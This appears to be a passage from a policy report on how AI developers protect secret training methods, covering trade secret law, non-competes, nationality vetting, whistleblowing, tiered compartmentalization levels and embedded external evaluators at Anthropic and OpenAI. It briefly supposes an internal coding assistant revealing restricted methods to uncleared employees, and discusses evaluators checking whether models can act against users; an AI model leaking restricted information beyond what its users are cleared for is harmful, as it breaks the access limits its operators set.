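Workshop participants consistently named human sources as the greatest concern. The experts also rated several methods as feasible for attackers at every level, from an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to roughly 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion. These methods included using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, obtaining secrets through former employees, tricking staff into giving access, and tampering with the outside software that a company uses. An amateur can succeed with these methods because they depend on a mistake or weakness at the company.

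Coding assistants could become another way for methods to leak. If a company gives an internal assistant access to most of its code, the assistant may reveal a restricted method to an employee who isn't cleared to see it. That would increase the number of people who know the method, though no outsider would be involved at that point.

The ratings are informed opinions and provide little evidence of how often anything happens. According to the study's methods chapter, the experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. A high score means that most of the experts thought an attack was possible, so a common route and a rare one could get the same score. The group was also small, with only twenty people. They rated how feasible it was to obtain a method, not whether the recipient could make it work, which is often harder.

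Still, the concern about employees seems justified. Ding was an insider, xAI's complaints are about departing staff, and the OpenAI intruder read employees' messages to each other.

### Remembered knowledge and the law

Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a law firm's analysis, concludes that proprietary training methods easily qualify as trade secrets under American law. It is less clear whether a model's answers qualify, because any customer can obtain them. The American developers treat distillation campaigns as breaches of their terms of service, but those terms may be of little use against a company in China.

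An employee who reconstructs a secret method from memory for a new employer can be liable, just like one who copies the file. But employees may keep using their general skill and experience, and in AI research the line between that experience and a company's secrets is very blurred. If a researcher steers her new team away from an experiment that failed at her last company, but doesn't say why, her old employer would struggle to find out, let alone prove that she had disclosed a secret.

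Confidentiality agreements help a little, because they can cover information that falls short of the legal definition of a trade secret. Breach of such an agreement is the first claim in xAI (2025), the complaint against Li. But suing the new employer is harder, as xAI found. In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit*, Tishler, a litigator, explains that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets.

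California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has since 1872 refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, which companies might otherwise use to stop researchers from joining a rival. Since 2024 the ban has also covered contracts that employees signed in other states. California courts also refuse to keep someone out of a job on the grounds that they would inevitably use what they know. Federal trade secret law similarly prevents judges from blocking a new job merely because of what someone knows.

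Britain is more permissive of non-competes. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some staff there. A researcher who waits a year before joining a competitor still remembers the old methods, but better ones may have replaced them by then. For secrets that soon go out of date, a non-compete is probably the most effective legal protection available.

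Restricting employees' moves between companies also has drawbacks for everyone else. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on noncompete agreements helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston by letting people and ideas move freely between firms. A leak that hurts one company may speed up the whole industry, including its safety research. A government worried about China might accept free movement between American companies and object only to movement abroad, but a foreign state can more easily steal knowledge held by five companies than by one.

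### Vetting by nationality

Ding is a Chinese national who took files for a Chinese start-up and applied to a Chinese government talent programme, so his case could be read as support for vetting staff by nationality. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, however, the judge said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if it had involved a different country.

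The argument for considering nationality is that even loyal employees can be coerced. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens to support state intelligence work, and the government can put pressure on relatives who still live there. RAND's catalogue of methods includes extortion, and an employee with family in China may be more exposed to it.

But nationality is a poor predictor of who will steal. Theodore Hall, one of the Soviet Union's spies at Los Alamos, was born in New York. As far as the judge could establish, Ding's motive was his own business. He secretly acted as chief executive of another company while working at Google, and a check on outside interests might have caught that regardless of his nationality.

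Broad exclusion would also deprive a company of much of its talent. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. Some of the researchers turned away would go to Chinese competitors. In most jobs, excluding them would also risk breaking federal law against discrimination by national origin.

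Broad suspicion has already led to a failed prosecution in the United States. In 2018 the Justice Department began a programme against Chinese economic espionage that also led to cases against academics over undisclosed ties to China. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021) covers the first of these academic cases to reach trial. The judge acquitted Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of fraud, finding that he had been caught in confusing rules and had made no definitive attempt to deceive the government. The department ended the programme in 2022.

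### Whistleblowing and Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Strict confidentiality can also stop employees from reporting dangers. Federal trade secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. But a company can take serious risks with AI without breaking any law. Toner told the Senate that existing whistleblower laws focus on outright illegality and leave AI whistleblowing "largely unprotected", and she supported a bill to change that.

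In June 2024 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked to be able to raise concerns about risk with boards, regulators and the public, and accepted that trade secrets should stay protected. That arrangement works for a complaint that a company skipped a safety test, but less well if the danger comes from a secret training method, because the employee can't explain the problem without describing the method. Confidential reporting to a regulator would suit such cases better than publication. Complete silence would also harm security, because the public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI only after people who knew about it talked to a reporter.

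Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI involved both kinds of disclosure. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to prevent foreign actors from stealing its key secrets. After a security incident, he sent it to some board members. He said human resources then gave him a formal warning, and that someone there told him it was racist to worry about Chinese Communist Party espionage.

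OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. By his account, the leak was a document about safety and security measures for future AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. When he asked what was confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him another warning.

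OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised did not lead to his departure. It disputed his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the 2023 intrusion and informed the board before he joined. Aschenbrenner admits sharing a document outside the company, so OpenAI may have had a genuine complaint about confidentiality but also punished him more harshly because of the memo.

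## What protection would take from companies and governments

Anyone who understands a method can leak it, so most plans for protecting methods begin with compartmentalization, which means limiting each person and system to the knowledge needed for the work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their five insight security levels (ISLs) largely on this practice. Each level adds measures to the ones below and is meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

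### One request at five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company. Its training team has a secret recipe that needs much less compute than competitors' methods. Dr. Chen, who works on a separate data selection team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data.

With no protection, she asks for the recipe on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A colleague pastes all of it into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. A thief who gets into any of those people's accounts has the recipe. At ISL1 the company encrypts and logs its messages and asks for a second proof of identity at login, but any employee can still open the recipe, so one stolen login may be enough to take it.

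At ISL2, teams share sensitive work only with people who need it. Dr. Chen's manager passes her request to the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. A thief who broke into her account would now get only her team's files and the summary. But this relies on good judgement, and no software would stop the team head from sending everything.

ISL3 gives each compartment a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement, and software keeps everyone else out. The recipe belongs to the ALPINE compartment, and Dr. Chen works in the SUMMIT compartment. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, then sends it to Dr. Chen through a channel that logs the transfer. Because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before, the system alerts security staff. A recruited insider could still pass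 on what she already knows, but she would struggle to collect other teams' secrets unnoticed.

At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a hacker who controls every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files. Two ALPINE staff must approve the summary, which carries a mark identifying its recipient. The operating system also tags any file Dr. Chen makes from the summary and blocks copies to unapproved places. The tagging and blocking are aimed at tricks like Linwei Ding's. According to his indictment, he pasted Google's source files into Apple Notes, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them.

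At ISL5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Its staff work in a separate shielded building, on a network with no connection to hers, and none of them also belongs to SUMMIT. Her request goes through administrators who aren't cleared for its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to a handover point on a removable drive under a two-person rule.

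| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Very small |
| ISL2 | A professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Small: training, exit procedures, less open sharing |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Slower collaboration, monitoring of staff, no personal devices or removable drives |
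| ISL4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's support | Isolated networks, no Wi-Fi, travel approval, searches on leaving |
| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a state's support | Secure buildings, government-style clearance, no remote work, possibly living on site |

For ISL5 the claim is weaker: a company could only "plausibly" say that it would stop most such operations.

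Dr. Chen gets a summary at every level from ISL2 up, and the summary may be valuable. In Patel and Han's experiment with public methods, better data saved more compute than better recipes, so a rival might well want to know which data makes a recipe work. The company can't withhold this from her without stopping her work. She also can't easily ask follow-up questions, and the ALPINE team may never hear an idea that would have improved its recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the ban on working in two compartments particularly difficult for AI research, which often combines ideas from several areas.

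Compartments are also better at stopping a spy agency from stealing all of a developer's secrets than at stopping it from stealing any. Suppose the agency has a 30% chance of getting into each of four compartments, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of getting into all four is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%, but its chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Getting into one may be enough for the agency if a single compact method is worth the effort.

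The 20 experts largely agreed about the lower levels, the need for compartments and the importance of personnel security. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most from intelligence work thought them essential against states. The measures that would slow research were the most controversial, though both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive.

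However, only one of the 20 listed AI research as an area of expertise, while four listed security engineering and four listed security leadership. The group was well qualified to judge which measures would stop an attacker, but less qualified to judge how much research a laboratory would lose by adopting them.

### Is the slowdown worth it?

Aschenbrenner thinks companies can keep their secrets. He estimates that only dozens of people at a company need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, even if many more need the general idea. The company could vet those people, separate them from other staff and monitor them closely. But he also says that thousands of people across the laboratories had access to the most important secrets.

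Aschenbrenner's other evidence is that quantitative trading firms already do this. Several people told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms stay ahead. It's a good example because AI developers' secrets are just as small. But trading firms don't sell a product that outsiders can study, and many can enforce non-competes that California forbids. They also have leaks. In 2024 Jane Street, one of the firms he has in mind, sued a competitor over a trading strategy that two former employees had allegedly taken with them, and the parties later settled.

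He accepts that security slows research, but argues that the United States would do better with 90% of its speed and its secrets intact than with full speed and everything instantly stolen. That is surely right for those two cases. Most real choices lie between them, and a simple sum shows how much depends on the leaks that remain:

lead after t years = starting lead + (own speed − rival's speed) × t

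Suppose the leading developer is one year ahead of its rival, measured in years of progress at the leader's pace without extra security. If that pace is 1.0, the rival would move at 0.6 on its own, and leaks increase its speed by 0.2. Extra security slows the leader by 0.1.

| | Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra security | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 years |
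| Security stops half the leaks | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 years |
| Security stops all leaks | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.6 years |

Security lengthens a developer's lead only if it slows the rival more than it slows the developer. With these invented figures, it must stop more than half the leaks. If leaks added only 0.1 to the rival's speed, even perfect security would neither lengthen nor shorten the lead. So the case for security is weak for methods that rivals would soon discover on their own, and stronger for methods they wouldn't.

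The result looks slightly better in calendar time. At a rate of 0.8, the rival needs 21 months to cover a gap of 1.4 years, and at 0.7 it needs 24 months. Stopping half the leaks delays the rival's arrival by three months, although the leader has also made less progress.

A company that accepts the slowdown alone also falls 0.2 years, or more than two months, behind an American competitor that doesn't, over a two-year period. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, because each company has a reason to skimp on security even if the country would gain from all of them adopting it. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, made the same complaint, saying that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

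### What companies do now

OpenAI has used compartments since at least the development of o1. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes "information tenting", in which staff could discuss the model only with colleagues who had clearance for it. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that OpenAI also compartmentalized code and data, and that it had introduced fingerprint scans. As reported, these measures are close to ISL3, with a few from ISL4.

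The tents evidently didn't cover everything. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub. The company replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one lacks critical details of its models.

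In October 2026 federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he also used an internal AI tool to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The documents weren't training recipes, but a tool that searches across teams could also let employees find recipes that compartments are meant to keep from them. In August, before the charges, OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, one person told Reuters.

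Other developers are also tightening security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building other staff can't enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic says it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk. It has also told investors that people apply for its jobs under false identities. Anthropic advertised 33 insider-risk jobs in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI advertised 22, up from 9, according to figures from the recruitment-data firm Revelio Labs in Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). The increase shows that the companies are worried, but it doesn't measure whether the new staff have made leaks less likely.

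### Rules about weights, not methods

Companies' public safety commitments mostly concern weights. The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around a summit in Seoul in May 2024 promised safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Anthropic's security standard for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise judge security by how hard it would be to steal a model. Many of the same controls help protect methods, but a company could meet these commitments while its researchers discuss all of its methods on Slack.

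California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. The framework doesn't have to cover how they secure methods. Theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, and theft of a training recipe isn't reportable, so a company probably wouldn't have to report an intrusion like the one at OpenAI in 2023. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, including its focus on weights.

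This gap is defensible because both laws aim to prevent catastrophes, and a dangerous model can cause one much sooner than a recipe that somebody still has to use. But the gap leaves the protection of methods almost entirely to companies' commercial judgement.

### What governments could add

American export rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule adding the weights of the largest closed models, those above a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, to its control list, but not the methods for training them. In May, it said it would rescind that rule. Anthropic says most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations, so the rule would not have covered them.

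Officials would find it harder to write a rule for methods, because they would have to define a secret technique without revealing it. The usual exemption for published information would also end the control as soon as anyone published the same idea. A company might need a licence before sharing its own methods with some of its researchers, while spies, who are already breaking the law, would ignore the requirement.

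On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published broader draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies, some of them concerning models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, and doesn't cover access through websites and apps. DeepSeek's published training algorithm would therefore stay free to use. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect. The draft suggests that China now thinks some of its own methods are worth protecting.

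Governments could also help companies defend themselves. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with developers against hackers and insider threats. The administration's promise to share intelligence about distillation may help developers find and close the accounts involved, but it would not punish whoever copied the model.

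Companies may be unable to reach the top levels on their own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that ISL5 might need government vetting and that suitable buildings can take years to construct and accredit. They advise companies that may need ISL4 or ISL5 to start planning now. Their ISL5 also limits some methods to people cleared by a single country, with no routine access for foreign nationals, so a laboratory would lose many of its researchers.

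Aschenbrenner goes further and wants researchers to work in rooms secured to government standards, with the National Security Agency regularly testing the defences. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that if China made stealing an AGI system's weights its top priority, it could probably succeed even after a crash security programme by private companies. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the probability below 10%. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI.

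*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues against a state-run AI project, partly because China would notice it and might respond with sabotage. Such a project would stop companies from undercutting each other on security, but it would put the best methods in one place, and Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite military secrecy.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

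Compartmentalizing secrets keeps out inspectors as well as spies. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Its solution is to show the information to outsiders, who report their conclusions. Since October 2026, six people from METR have worked at Anthropic with access similar to an employee's.

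Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR may disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. When Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from the November assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

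The public still learned something new from the arrangement. Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A figure like 1.97 doesn't show a rival how to achieve the speedup, so there is little security reason to keep it from the public. There may be more reason to withhold the evidence behind it, if that evidence shows how the company's research agents work.

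OpenAI's terms are tighter. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each also works within an agreed scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts this with the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but says it doesn't meet that commitment.

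Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Its pilot places six people at OpenAI for four months. By December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the work and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. OpenAI did agree that Apollo could publicly describe the limits on its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

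Withholding evidence from independent reviewers is a more serious restriction than redacting a report, because nobody outside the company can then check the conclusion. When only the report is redacted, reviewers have still seen the evidence and can say whether the conclusion holds. SB 53 has a weaker version of this safeguard. Developers may redact trade secrets from their published frameworks, but must give a general justification and keep the full text for five years.

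Stronger security would make outside evaluation harder. An evaluator who follows a model from training through to internal use needs to see several compartments, but ISL5 forbids this for staff in the most sensitive compartments. A company at that level would have to either exempt its evaluators, making a few people especially valuable to recruit as spies, or give each compartment its own evaluator, leaving no outsider able to judge the whole process.
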